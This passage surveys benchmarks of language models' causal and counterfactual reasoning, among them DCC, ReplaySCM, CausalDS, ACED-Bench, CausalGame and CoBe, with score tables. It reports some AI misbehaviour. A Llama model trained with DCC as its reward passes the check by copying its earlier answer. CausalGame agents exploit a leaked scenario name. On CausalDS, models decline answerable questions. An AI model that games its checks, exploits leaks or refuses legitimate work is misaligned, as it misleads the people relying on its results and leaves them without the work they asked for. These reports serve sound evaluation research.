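DCC can also serve as a filter. If the first and last answers disagree, the model discards its whole response and tries again until they match. Across Lin and colleagues' experiments, this took an average of 3.97 attempts. They tried it on the original benchmarks and on altered versions from RE-IMAGINE:

| Questions | Effect of resampling |
|---|---|
| GSM8K with an added condition | Substantial improvement |
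| GSM8K with irrelevant information | Substantial improvement, except for Qwen models given worked examples |
| CruxEval with a changed text string | Llama models improved, Phi and Qwen models got worse |
| Original GSM8K | Little or no improvement over worked examples alone |
| Original CruxEval | Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini improved |

The worked examples, which show the test's format, seem to have disrupted the Qwen models' usual reasoning. When Lin and colleagues gave these models only instructions, resampling improved their scores on both altered versions of GSM8K.

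The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the counterfactual step. The models using DCC made about four attempts per question, while the comparison models made one. An answer that a model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right, so asking the original question several times and taking the most common answer might also have helped. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

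### Passing without reasoning

A model gets a perfect DCC score if it gives the same answer to every question, or if it answers the original question correctly and then ignores all changes. The table shows how five imaginary models might answer the question about the toys when a tester raises the total from 62 to 70 and then changes it back.

| Model | Total is 62 | Total is 70 | Total is 62 again | Passes DCC? | Responds to the change? |
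|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 14 | 22 | 14 | yes | yes |
| Overlooks one block | 15 | 23 | 15 | yes | yes |
| Ignores changes | 14 | 14 | 14 | yes | no |
| Always answers 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes | no |
| Fails to undo the change | 14 | 22 | 22 | no | yes |

A sensitivity score detects the two models that do not respond to the change, and it does not always require an answer key. Adding 8 to the total must add 8 to the number of balls, whatever that number was, and painting the blocks must add none. The model that overlooks a block rightly passes all these checks, because it handles the change correctly even though its answers are wrong.

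Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) showed the same problem with pictures in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They tested programs that take a coloured, handwritten digit and draw what it would have looked like with a different value or colour. For comparison, they included a program that returned every picture unchanged. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when the task was to change the digit, a classifier found the requested digit in only 10.5% of its pictures, about the rate expected by chance. Another program, which ignored the original picture and drew a new one, produced the requested digit 97% of the time but scored badly on composition and reversibility.

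The two goals can also conflict in more capable systems. When Monteiro and colleagues edited photographs of faces, keeping more of the original picture made the program less likely to add or remove a smile as requested. Reporting only one of the scores would hide this trade-off. Monteiro and colleagues also found that repeating a test can reveal small errors. When one program redrew pictures without being asked to change anything, they changed only slightly the first time, but after ten rounds they were almost as different from the originals as unrelated pictures.

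Another weakness of DCC is that the model normally writes all three answers in one response, so it can see its first answer when it writes the last and may copy it. Lin and colleagues found an example after training Llama 3.2 3B for longer than usual with DCC as the reward. The question was about a man who reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than another person. The model wrongly decided that he met this condition and answered 55. When it later had to undo a change, it restated the change instead and answered 55 again, which was enough to pass the test.

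Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early to prevent copying. Where the risk of copying is greater, they suggest running the three steps as separate responses and giving each step only the answer from the step before, so the model cannot see its first answer when it writes the last. They recommend this only when necessary because it takes more computation. They do not report results for it.

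Collecting the answers in separate responses would not catch a model that always answers 7 or ignores changes, so the sensitivity score is still needed. The last prompt also has to include both the change and its reversal, because otherwise it would just repeat the original question. Repeating the original question is still useful as a control, because a model that often answers it differently each time will also fail DCC by chance.

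### Computing an effect whole and in parts

Another way to check answers against each other is to compare an effect with the product or sum of its parts. Maasch and colleagues do this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that an outcome would occur with the cause but not without it.

Suppose smoke determines whether the sensor trips in 80% of rooms, and the sensor determines whether the alarm sounds in 90%. If the two are independent, smoke determines whether the alarm sounds in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of rooms. A model that estimates 0.8 and 0.9 for the two steps but 0.5 for the whole path is inconsistent, and the tester can see this without knowing the true values.

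Maasch and colleagues prove that this multiplication works if three conditions hold. Every route from the cause to the effect must pass through the variable that separates the parts, here the sensor. There must be no hidden common causes, and no cause may prevent its effect. PN and the probability of sufficiency do not combine as simply.

Other consistency rules also hold only under certain conditions. For example, a total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects only if the causal relationships are linear. In CLadder's alarm-clock story, the husband's direct effect on the ringing is +0.323 and his indirect effect is −0.230, which add up to +0.093. The total effect is +0.098, because the combined effect of husband and wife is not quite the sum of their separate effects. A tester who expected an exact match would mark correct answers as inconsistent.

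For their experiment, Maasch and colleagues used a puzzle about eight people at a party. Each is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other people are happy. Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine and then Daphne. The test has four steps:

1. Describe the rules and how many candies each person gets.
2. Ask whether Yasmin is happy if Xinyu is happy regardless of the candies, and again if Xinyu is unhappy regardless.
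3. Repeat this for many distributions of candies, and calculate the PNS from the yes-or-no answers.
4. Do the same for the parts of the path, such as Xinyu to Celine and Celine to Yasmin, and compare their product with the PNS for the whole path.

Maasch and colleagues calculated 1,000 estimates of each quantity for each model. They called a model's reasoning "valid" for a quantity if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value, and "consistent" if at least 90% of the products were within 10% of the model's own estimate for the whole path.

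A model that doubles both the PNS for the whole path and the products of the parts is consistent but not valid. With these margins, a model can also be valid without being consistent. If the true value is 0.50, estimates of 0.46 and 0.54 are both close enough to it to be valid but too far from each other to be consistent.

Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent, and five were neither. When the prompt included worked examples, on average more than 95% of GPT-4o's products were within 10% of the true value, but none of its direct estimates for Xinyu and Yasmin were. GPT-4o handled nearby relationships well enough to imply the right answer for the whole path, yet it got that answer wrong when asked directly. In some responses, it followed only part of the path.

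Maasch and colleagues intended the experiment to demonstrate the method, not to rank models, and they used only one puzzle. Their project page offers a program that generates larger puzzles on other themes, including one based on clinical notes. Some versions avoid numbers, which helps separate poor arithmetic from poor causal reasoning. But the method needs many answers. In the original experiment, Maasch and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of background conditions for each quantity and repeated each set five times.

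The tester can compare the whole with its parts without an answer key, but still has to know which variables affect which. This test has the same weakness as DCC, because a model that follows a crude rule can be perfectly consistent. A model that always answers "yes" gives the same answer whether Xinyu is happy or not, so its PNS is 0 for every pair of people, and 0 × 0 = 0. A model that assumes everyone shares the mood of whoever's mood the question changes has a PNS of 1 for every pair, and 1 × 1 = 1. The tester can catch the first model by including a distribution of candies in which Xinyu's mood clearly decides Celine's, and the second by asking whether changing Yasmin's mood would affect Xinyu's, which it cannot.

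## Finding a hidden causal model from data and experiments

In most of the tests so far, the prompt states the causal rules, or at least which variables affect which. Scientists and engineers usually have to work out the causal structure first, from records and experiments. Several benchmarks from 2026 give language models the same task. Some supply all the evidence at the start, and others let the model choose experiments within a fixed budget.

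### What observation leaves open

Suppose a control panel has a red, an amber and a green light. The wiring could be a chain, in which red affects amber and amber affects green, or a fork, in which amber affects both red and green. In both cases, the light with no cause is on half the time, and each of the others matches its cause 90% of the time.

| | Chain: red → amber → green | Fork: red ← amber → green |
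|---|---|---|
| Red and amber match | 90% | 90% |
| Amber and green match | 90% | 90% |
| Red and green match | 82% | 82% |
| Green is on after somebody forces red on | 82% | 50% |

Nobody can tell the two panels apart just by watching them, however long. In both, once we know the state of the amber light, the red light gives no extra information about the green one. Researchers call the causal graphs of such panels Markov equivalent. A single experiment, forcing the red light on, is enough to tell them apart.

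Observation rules out some causal structures. If red and green both affected amber but not each other, they would match only half the time. But observation often can't show which of two linked variables affects the other, and a written list of correlations has the same limit. A model can sometimes work out the direction from general knowledge, such as that smoke sets off alarms and alarms do not cause smoke, but then the test partly measures recall. If a test writer removes the familiar names, the evidence has to include experiments, or "cannot tell" has to count as a correct answer.

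### ReplaySCM: writing a causal model that runs

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives the language model evidence that includes experiments. Each of the 1,300 problems comes from a hidden structural causal model whose variables are all 0 or 1. The prompt contains several "worlds", which are tables of observations made under different interventions. The language model has to write a rule for every variable that has a cause, using the operators "not", "and", "or", "xor" and "iff" (if and only if). It gets one attempt and no tools.

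A program then "replays" each row of data with the submitted rules:

1. It sets every forced variable to its forced value.
2. It copies the roots, which are the variables without causes, from the observed row.
3. It computes the remaining variables with the submitted rules.
4. It compares the results with what actually happened.

Suppose there is one root, R, and one other variable, Y, with the hidden rule Y = not R. In one world, R is 0 and Y is 1. In another, an intervention sets R to 1, and Y is 0. The rule "not R" reproduces both worlds, and the rule "R" reproduces neither. The longer rule "not (R and R)" would also get full marks, because only the behaviour of the rules counts. The strictest score requires a submission to reproduce every world in the prompt and every held-out world, whose interventions the model has not seen.

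Batzoglou varies how much of the structure the prompt reveals. In the Ordered setting, the prompt lists the variables from causes to effects. In Block-order, it only groups them roughly into earlier and later. In Hidden-order, it identifies the roots but gives no order for the rest, and in Hidden-roots, it gives neither the roots nor the order. The table shows the percentage of problems in which each system reproduced all the worlds in the prompt ("fits") and the percentage in which it also reproduced all the held-out ones ("predicts").

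| System | Ordered: fits | Ordered: predicts | Hidden-order: fits | Hidden-order: predicts | Hidden-roots: fits | Hidden-roots: predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| bnlearn with rule fitting | 99.6 | 59.6 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 53.0 |
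| Symbolic search | 98.0 | 59.6 | 90.0 | 53.6 | 95.0 | 56.0 |

The last two systems are not language models. In one, the statistics package bnlearn proposes which variables affect which, and another program finds rules that fit the proposal. The other, a symbolic search, looks directly for rules that reproduce the worlds in the prompt.

These baselines show that the problems are solvable, but that the evidence is often incomplete. The bnlearn system fitted nearly every problem but mispredicted at least one held-out world in about 40% of them, presumably because more than one causal model fitted the data. A score of 100% is therefore not a realistic target. When GPT-5.4 fitted the evidence in the Ordered setting, it predicted all the held-out worlds correctly 56% of the time, close to bnlearn's 60%. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be finding any model that fits, although the problems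 it fitted may have been the easier ones.

Batzoglou supports this with a version of the test that adds worlds until his searches find no rival model that fits them all. In this version, every language model answer that fitted the prompt also predicted the held-out worlds. Scores still tended to be lower when he hid the order of the variables.

The effect of hiding the order depends on the model. On the 100 problems in both settings, Claude Opus 4.6 fitted 58% with the order and 28% without it, while GPT-5.4 fitted 58% with it and 62% without it. When the roots were hidden as well, every language model did far worse, but the two baselines were much less affected.

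Answers were often partly right. In the Hidden-order setting, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.89 for identifying each variable's direct causes, but only 28% of its answers had all of them right, and one missing cause can make a prediction wrong. Language models did much better when they started from a causal model that already fit the data. In another part of the benchmark, the prompt supplies such a model, and the task is to write a different one that also fits and propose an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 95% of the Hidden-order problems, but it had found a fitting model from scratch for only 11% of them.

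### CausalDS: estimating an effect or declining to

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests something closer to a data analyst's job. Each of its 953 scenes has an invented story, a table of data and a set of questions. The language model works as an agent that can write and run programs and use the results, but it cannot collect more data. Some tables replace an important variable with several noisy measurements of it.

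In one scene, a government subsidizes farmers to irrigate their land, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether a farmer irrigates and how much soil erodes. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so statisticians call it an instrument. CLadder's question about colleges and salaries has the same structure, and its expected answer depends on an assumption missing from the prompt. Leban and colleagues do not allow such assumptions, so the correct answer is to abstain if the causal graph and the data leave an effect undetermined.

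The overall CausalDSScore combines three kinds of loss, so lower is better:

- For yes-or-no and other discrete answers, the loss is the share that are wrong. This group also includes every question on which the model should have abstained or did abstain.
- For numerical answers, the loss combines the median error of single estimates with the average penalty for intervals. Both are relative to the size of the true value.
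- For sets, such as a list of causal links, the loss is the median of 1 − F1.

The score is the average of the three, weighted by the number of questions of each kind. On the 100-question "realistic" exam, GPT-6 Astra got 96.1% of 34 discrete questions right, had a loss of 0.507 on 39 numerical ones, and had almost no loss on the other 27. Its score is 0.34 × 0.039 + 0.39 × 0.507 + 0.27 × 0 ≈ 0.21, and nearly all of that comes from the numerical answers.

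Intervals can dominate the score because misses are penalized heavily. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, all divided by 1 plus the size of that value. If the true effect is 1, an interval from 0.8 to 1.3 gets a penalty of 0.5/2 = 0.25, while a narrower interval from 1.1 to 1.3 gets (0.2 + 40 × 0.1)/2 = 2.1. The penalty is capped at 10 per question.

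Leban and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, with high reasoning effort where available. They also wrote a 200-question "hard" exam, in which most of the data tables have severe measurement noise.

| Model | Realistic exam: score | Realistic exam: discrete answers right | Hard exam: score | Hard exam: discrete answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 96.1% | 0.733 | 90.4% |
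| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 72.8% | 0.559 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 78.7% | 0.963 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.281 | 73.5% | 0.639 | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.294 | 68.6% | 0.627 | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 81.0% | 1.416 | 69.0% |
| Median of all 12 models | 0.297 | 73% | 0.965 | 70% |

Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam include some questions that it refused to answer on safety grounds. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues excluded scenes that had triggered such refusals.

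GPT-6 Astra got the most discrete answers right on both exams but came fourth on the hard one because its intervals were poor. The scoring may also reward excessive caution, because declining to answer an answerable question adds a loss of 1, the same as a wrong discrete answer, while a bad interval can add 10. GLM 5.3, which came first on the hard exam, wrongly declined to answer about six to ten times per run, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Comparisons of models on CausalDS should therefore include the separate losses as well as the total.

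Every model recovered the causal graph described in the story almost perfectly, so misreading did not explain their errors. The most common reasoning error was to treat an undetermined effect as if the data determined it, usually because the scene contained an instrument. Several models answered nearly every answerable question on the realistic exam correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Models also tended to be overconfident in their estimates. About three quarters of the intervals that missed the true value were in the right place but too narrow.

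### ACED-Bench: choosing what to test

An agent that can run experiments has to decide which ones are worth running. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, with one suite of questions and one of repairs.

In the query suite, the agent faces a hidden causal model with 10 to 30 variables and has four turns to request data and answer. It can request observational data or data from interventions it specifies. One task is to find a change to a medical screening programme that detects disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. A wider blood panel raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false alarms almost unchanged, but the agent can discover this only by comparing the options on both outcomes.

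The main score is the share of 70 such tasks that the agent gets right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 94%, with a "modular" design that separates planning, analysis and interpretation. The median for the 17 models with this design was 69%. Models that guessed without any data scored between 38% and 58% on a slightly larger set of tasks, so the agents' lower scores are not impressive.

Some of the differences between models may come from the interface. A Claude model translated the agents' requests into commands for the simulator. It produced a valid command for 93.8% of requests from Claude agents but only 79.4% of those from other models, and each rejected request used up one of the four turns. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with the modular design and 77% with a simpler one that could also run code.

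In the repair suite, the output of a production system has dropped, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix without being told what to compare. In one world, a greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day when the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate interferes with the plants' nutrients and damages their leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with the yield but do not affect it. The program that builds each world assigns these roles to the controls at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is little help.

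The agent can run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and can set any of about 25 controls. It sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can also analyse earlier data with code. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues score a fix by how much of the best possible improvement it achieves:

B = (output with the fix − output with no change) / (output with the best fix − output with no change)

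In the greenhouse, the best watering rate raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. A fix is scored by the share of this gain it achieves, so one that reached 900 would score 210/350 = 0.6. A fix needs at least 0.9 to pass, which is a yield of about 1,005. The agent also has to explain the cause by naming a signal that tracks it, the misleading correlations, and which direction each relevant control works in. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

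GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted over three runs on 54 worlds, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the 12 models scored 2% or less. Single runs are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs on the same worlds.

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so the researchers could trace where each investigation stopped. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each agent reached each stage in its first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the real cause.

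| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
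| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Most failed repairs failed because the agent never tested a fix that worked. Agents that did test one recommended it 95% of the time. Weaker agents often never tested an effective control by itself, while the GPT-6 models usually found the right control but missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

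Models misused good evidence more often in the query suite. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues removed the limit on turns, 35% of the failed attempts had already produced strong evidence for the right answer.

Memory and the number of experiments allowed also affected the repairs. When GPT-6 Astra could see its whole conversation, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 17% to 30% when it could run twice as many experiments. But no model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

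A simple program fixed 51% of the worlds, almost matching the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53%. The program takes one batch of observations, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It too failed on the two hardest types of world. So even a strong agent's success rate on this test doesn't show that it investigated in a sophisticated way.

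### CausalGame: learning from the drones that return

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the available data can also be systematically misleading. The agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect seven components, aiming for as many drones as possible to survive a mission.

In the "antenna trap" scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms break some antennas, and those drones are more likely to return. The agent can inspect only the drones that return, so it sees many broken antennas and may decide to strengthen the antenna. A stronger antenna makes the drones easier to detect, so the best design leaves it weak. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university that led the work, compares this to the Second World War bombers that returned with bullet holes. The statistician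 Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit in other places had not come back.

The other family of scenarios has a hidden common cause. Electromagnetic interference destroys drones and is strongest at low altitude, so low altitude itself looks dangerous.

The agent has 200 drones to use in up to ten trial deployments. It then submits one design and a short report explaining the choice. The simulator tests the design on 1,000 drones, and other language models grade the report out of 16 points, 11 of which are for causal reasoning.

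Chen, Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios in *CausalGame* (29 models, according to the conference abstract). Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%. According to MBZUAI, all the models scored between 59% and 68%, and winning required 75%. The best possible designs achieve 78–85%. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave 49%, and choosing a design at random gave 52%. More reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at "high" and 65.4% at the highest setting.

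The reports were worse than the designs. On each of the three criteria for causal reasoning, about nine in ten sessions got no credit. Some agents therefore found a reasonable design by trial and error without identifying why it worked.

The agents' failures came partly from poor experiments and partly from poor use of the results. In 74% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. In about 10%, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this once after seeing 70% of its drones survive. The biased data also hurt performance, since average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when Chen, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a balanced sample.

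The comparison with the best possible design is harsh, however, because that design comes from full knowledge of the hidden model. An agent that spreads 200 drones over ten deployments has only 20 in each. If a design's true survival rate is 70%, the rate in a batch of 20 will be off by 10 points or more almost half the time, so an agent may abandon a good design because of bad luck. CausalGame has no baseline, like ACED-Bench's simple program, to show what a competent experimenter could achieve with the same budget.

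In early runs, the game's software accidentally exposed the name of the hidden scenario, and some agents found it. Their survival rates were on average 18.5 points higher than after the researchers removed the name, which suggests that finding the cause was harder for the agents than acting on it. The published scores come from the corrected version.

### OpenLock: a test that one model always passed

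Language models pass some tests of this kind. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used OpenLock, a puzzle that earlier researchers had given to people. It has seven levers and a door. In each attempt, the solver moves two levers and then tries the door. The solver has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open it.

In the "common cause" version, one lever unlocks three others, any of which then opens the door. In the "common effect" version, any of three levers unlocks the same final lever. The other levers do nothing. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ways to choose a first and a second lever, so a solver who tried them at random without repeats would find all three solutions within 30 attempts about 35% of the time.

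Xiang and colleagues ran about 30 agents per model on each version, describing the levers in text, and compared the agents' results with the earlier results from 80 people.

| Solver | Common cause: solved | Common cause: average attempts | Common effect: solved | Common effect: average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.0% | 19.4 | 65.0% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.1 | 100% | 10.0 |
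| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 11.8 | 66.7% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.7% | 16.9 | 86.7% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 18.6 | 86.2% | 20.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash solved every trial in fewer than half as many attempts as people needed. It also solved every trial from pictures alone, while GPT-5.2's success rate with pictures fell to 38.7% on one version and 10.3% on the other.

OpenLock is much easier than the drone game or the repair suite. Each action has an immediate and certain result, nothing filters the data, and the agent receives its full history. The failures on the other tests therefore seem to come more from noise, misleading records and the large choice of experiments than from a complete inability of language models to experiment.

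Xiang and colleagues still see an important difference between models and people. In another experiment, they told each model the solutions to an earlier puzzle with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. People with experience of such a puzzle had needed 13.9 attempts instead of 20.7. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 9.1 to 7.3, and no other model improved significantly. People also found their first solution faster, but none of the models did. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can use an abstract structure only after they have connected it to the new puzzle.

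Part of this has a simpler explanation. Knowing that one lever unlocks three others does not reveal which lever it is, so that knowledge should help more after the first solution than before it. People may also have been faster because they had practised on the earlier puzzle, while the models had only read about it.

### Can a language model stand in for an experiment?

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that some failures are built into the way language models learn. Their claim concerns causal graphs that produce almost, but not exactly, the same data. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference between the scores a model gives to two similar answers is at most:

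B × κ × √(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two answers look to the model, κ limits the size of the model's internal representations, and B limits how much weight the model can put on small differences between them. If B × κ is 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows only 0.02. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because descriptions of two large graphs can agree on nearly every word, which leaves the model almost no basis for choosing the right one.

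The proof covers fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt, but only if training barely changes how the model represents text. It is unclear how well this describes current models, which may reason for thousands of words or write a program to do the analysis. The main illustration is also mistaken. Roy and Parbhoo use a chain and a fork like those on the control panel and state that the two are not Markov equivalent. They are equivalent, so no method could tell them apart from observations alone, and the example shows a limit of the data rather than of training.

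Their proposed remedy is an agent called A-CBO, which works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several causal graphs.
2. A separate program chooses the question about an intervention that would best distinguish them, such as "Would green change if somebody forced red on?"
3. The language model answers several times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer, and chooses another question.

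Despite the name "interventional agent", nobody carries out the intervention, and the language model answers from the same text as before. If that text describes only the correlations on the control panel, it doesn't determine the answer, and the program's confidence will rise based on guesses. A-CBO can still help when the text does determine the answer, because it divides a hard question into easier ones and keeps track of their answers.

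Roy and Parbhoo's guarantee overstates how quickly the procedure finds the right graph. For eight candidate graphs and a language model that is right 99% of the time, their formula gives at least a 92% probability of finding the correct graph after one question. But a yes-or-no answer can only divide eight graphs into two groups, so it takes at least three questions to single one out.

The experimental support is limited too. Roy and Parbhoo report that A-CBO matched fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause, an existing test with up to six variables, and beat them by an average of 24% on a new test with 7 to 24 variables. But the correct answer to all 18,000 questions in the new test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

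ACED-Bench, where a simulator carries out the interventions and returns new data, provides better support for leaving the choice of questions to a separate program. On the query suite's main tasks, a conventional program that chose its experiments to suit each question scored 96%, compared with 94% for the best language model agent.

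## Judging open-ended answers and predictions about real policies

Researchers can use a simulator to check answers about a drone design or a watering rate, but nobody has a simulator for a world in which smartphones never caught on. Two good accounts of that world might reach different conclusions. Some researchers therefore grade the explanation instead of the conclusion, usually with another language model as the judge. Others ask only about interventions that really happened, such as a new law or a drug trial, and compare the model's answers with the published results.

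### WhatIfBench: from free text to a graph to a score

*The Illusion of What If* grades explanations. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions from websites such as Quora and *xkcd What If*. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 mix the two. One asks what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The model answers in ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 then scores the answer using a procedure called PRISM:

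1. Split the answer into short claims, such as "women pilots die in combat" and "Americans debate women's citizenship".
2. Draw an arrow between related claims and label it. Only causes, conditions, results and consequences count as causal links.
3. For each causal link, decide whether the answer explicitly supports it in that direction. The percentage that pass is the Process Metric.
4. Give the answer 1 to 10 points on each criterion in a rubric written for that question. The average, multiplied by 10, is the Rubric Metric.
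5. Average the two metrics to get the final score.

One published answer to the question about pilots predicted a modest military benefit and a much larger social effect. It got 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 points on its five criteria, so its Rubric Metric was 50. It got the 3 because it never explained what earlier change would have led the armed forces to accept women. If 13 of the answer's 20 causal links had passed, its Process Metric would have been 65 and its final score 57.5.

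The Process Metric does not test whether a link is true. If an answer clearly stated that women pilots would have made the aircraft fly faster, that link would pass, and only the rubric could penalise the mistake. However, the rubric can include criteria that go beyond the question. One criterion for the pilot question rewards comparisons with Soviet women pilots, although the only instruction in the prompt is to answer carefully and directly.

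| Model | Process Metric | Rubric Metric | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

Four much smaller models scored between 40.8 and 44.4. An answer that only restated the question scored 6.0, close to the minimum of 5 (the Rubric Metric cannot fall below 10). Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point.

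All six models had higher Process Metrics on science questions than on history questions. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 on science and 57.4 on history. But with the CausalCoT prompt, which sets out steps for causal reasoning, it scored 64.0 on science and 68.3 on history. The gap between subjects may depend partly on how the model lays out its answer.

The researchers also sorted weak answers, those with a final score below 60, by type of failure. An answer can have several.

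| Failure | Meaning | GPT-5.5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise drift | The answer departs from the supposed change, for example by having people order taxis on their smartphones | 14.5% | 30–39% |
| Causal gap | A link has no support, or a step is missing | 49.3% | 60–70% |
| Topology fragmentation | The chain of consequences breaks into disconnected pieces | 42.0% | 37–55% |
| Mechanism missing | The answer gives too little detail about how an effect comes about | 18.8% | 30–57% |
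| Rubric misalignment | The answer does not meet the question's own criteria | 15.9% | 28–55% |

These are percentages of the weak answers only. The researchers assigned the labels using PRISM's scores and the judge's comments, so the percentages are not independent evidence about what goes wrong.

WhatIfBench ranks six models in nearly the same order as a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.94), whereas the correlation for CounterBench is 0.37. With so few models, it is hard to tell how far WhatIfBench measures counterfactual reasoning in particular. The WhatIfBench paper also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.57% on CounterBench, but Clarke and colleagues measured about 50%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

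### CoBe: editing a story without changing its causes

Answers to a narrower task are easier to check. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues give a model a short story and ask it to rewrite the story as if one event had been different. The benchmark has 2,377 stories, averaging 38 words each.

In one story, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules surgery, and the staff prepare the operating room. The model must rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. A counterfactual edit should leave the bone broken, because the surgeon's decision cannot affect the scan. In the sample solution, the baffled staff report him to the hospital's medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the bone was intact and the patient had inflamed soft tissue. This story is plausible, but it changes the patient's original injury. Raghavan and colleagues call this associational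 generation, because the model writes whatever usually accompanies the new condition.

A rewrite can fail in five ways:

- It changes something that the altered event could not affect.
- It leaves a consequence of that event unchanged.
- It uses the wrong connecting word, such as "because" where "despite" is needed.
- It moves a quantity in the wrong direction.
- It changes an unstated background fact, such as where the sun is in the morning.

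A rewrite is marked wrong if it fails any check. With medium or default reasoning, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.71% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.42%, an average of 53.94%. Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 48.48%, about five points below that average. The strict scoring makes these scores lower than they would be if each check counted separately. For example, a model that passed each of three independent checks 82% of the time would score only 55%.

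Some of the answer keys are debatable. In one story, the narrator is going to a morning ceremony at a temple, hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. The model has to edit the story so that parking is abundant. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, which is an error under the answer key because the ceremony is still in the morning. But many readers would assume that the narrator left early because of the parking.

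### The reliability of model judges

Both benchmarks depend on a language model's verdicts, and both research teams compared these with human ones.

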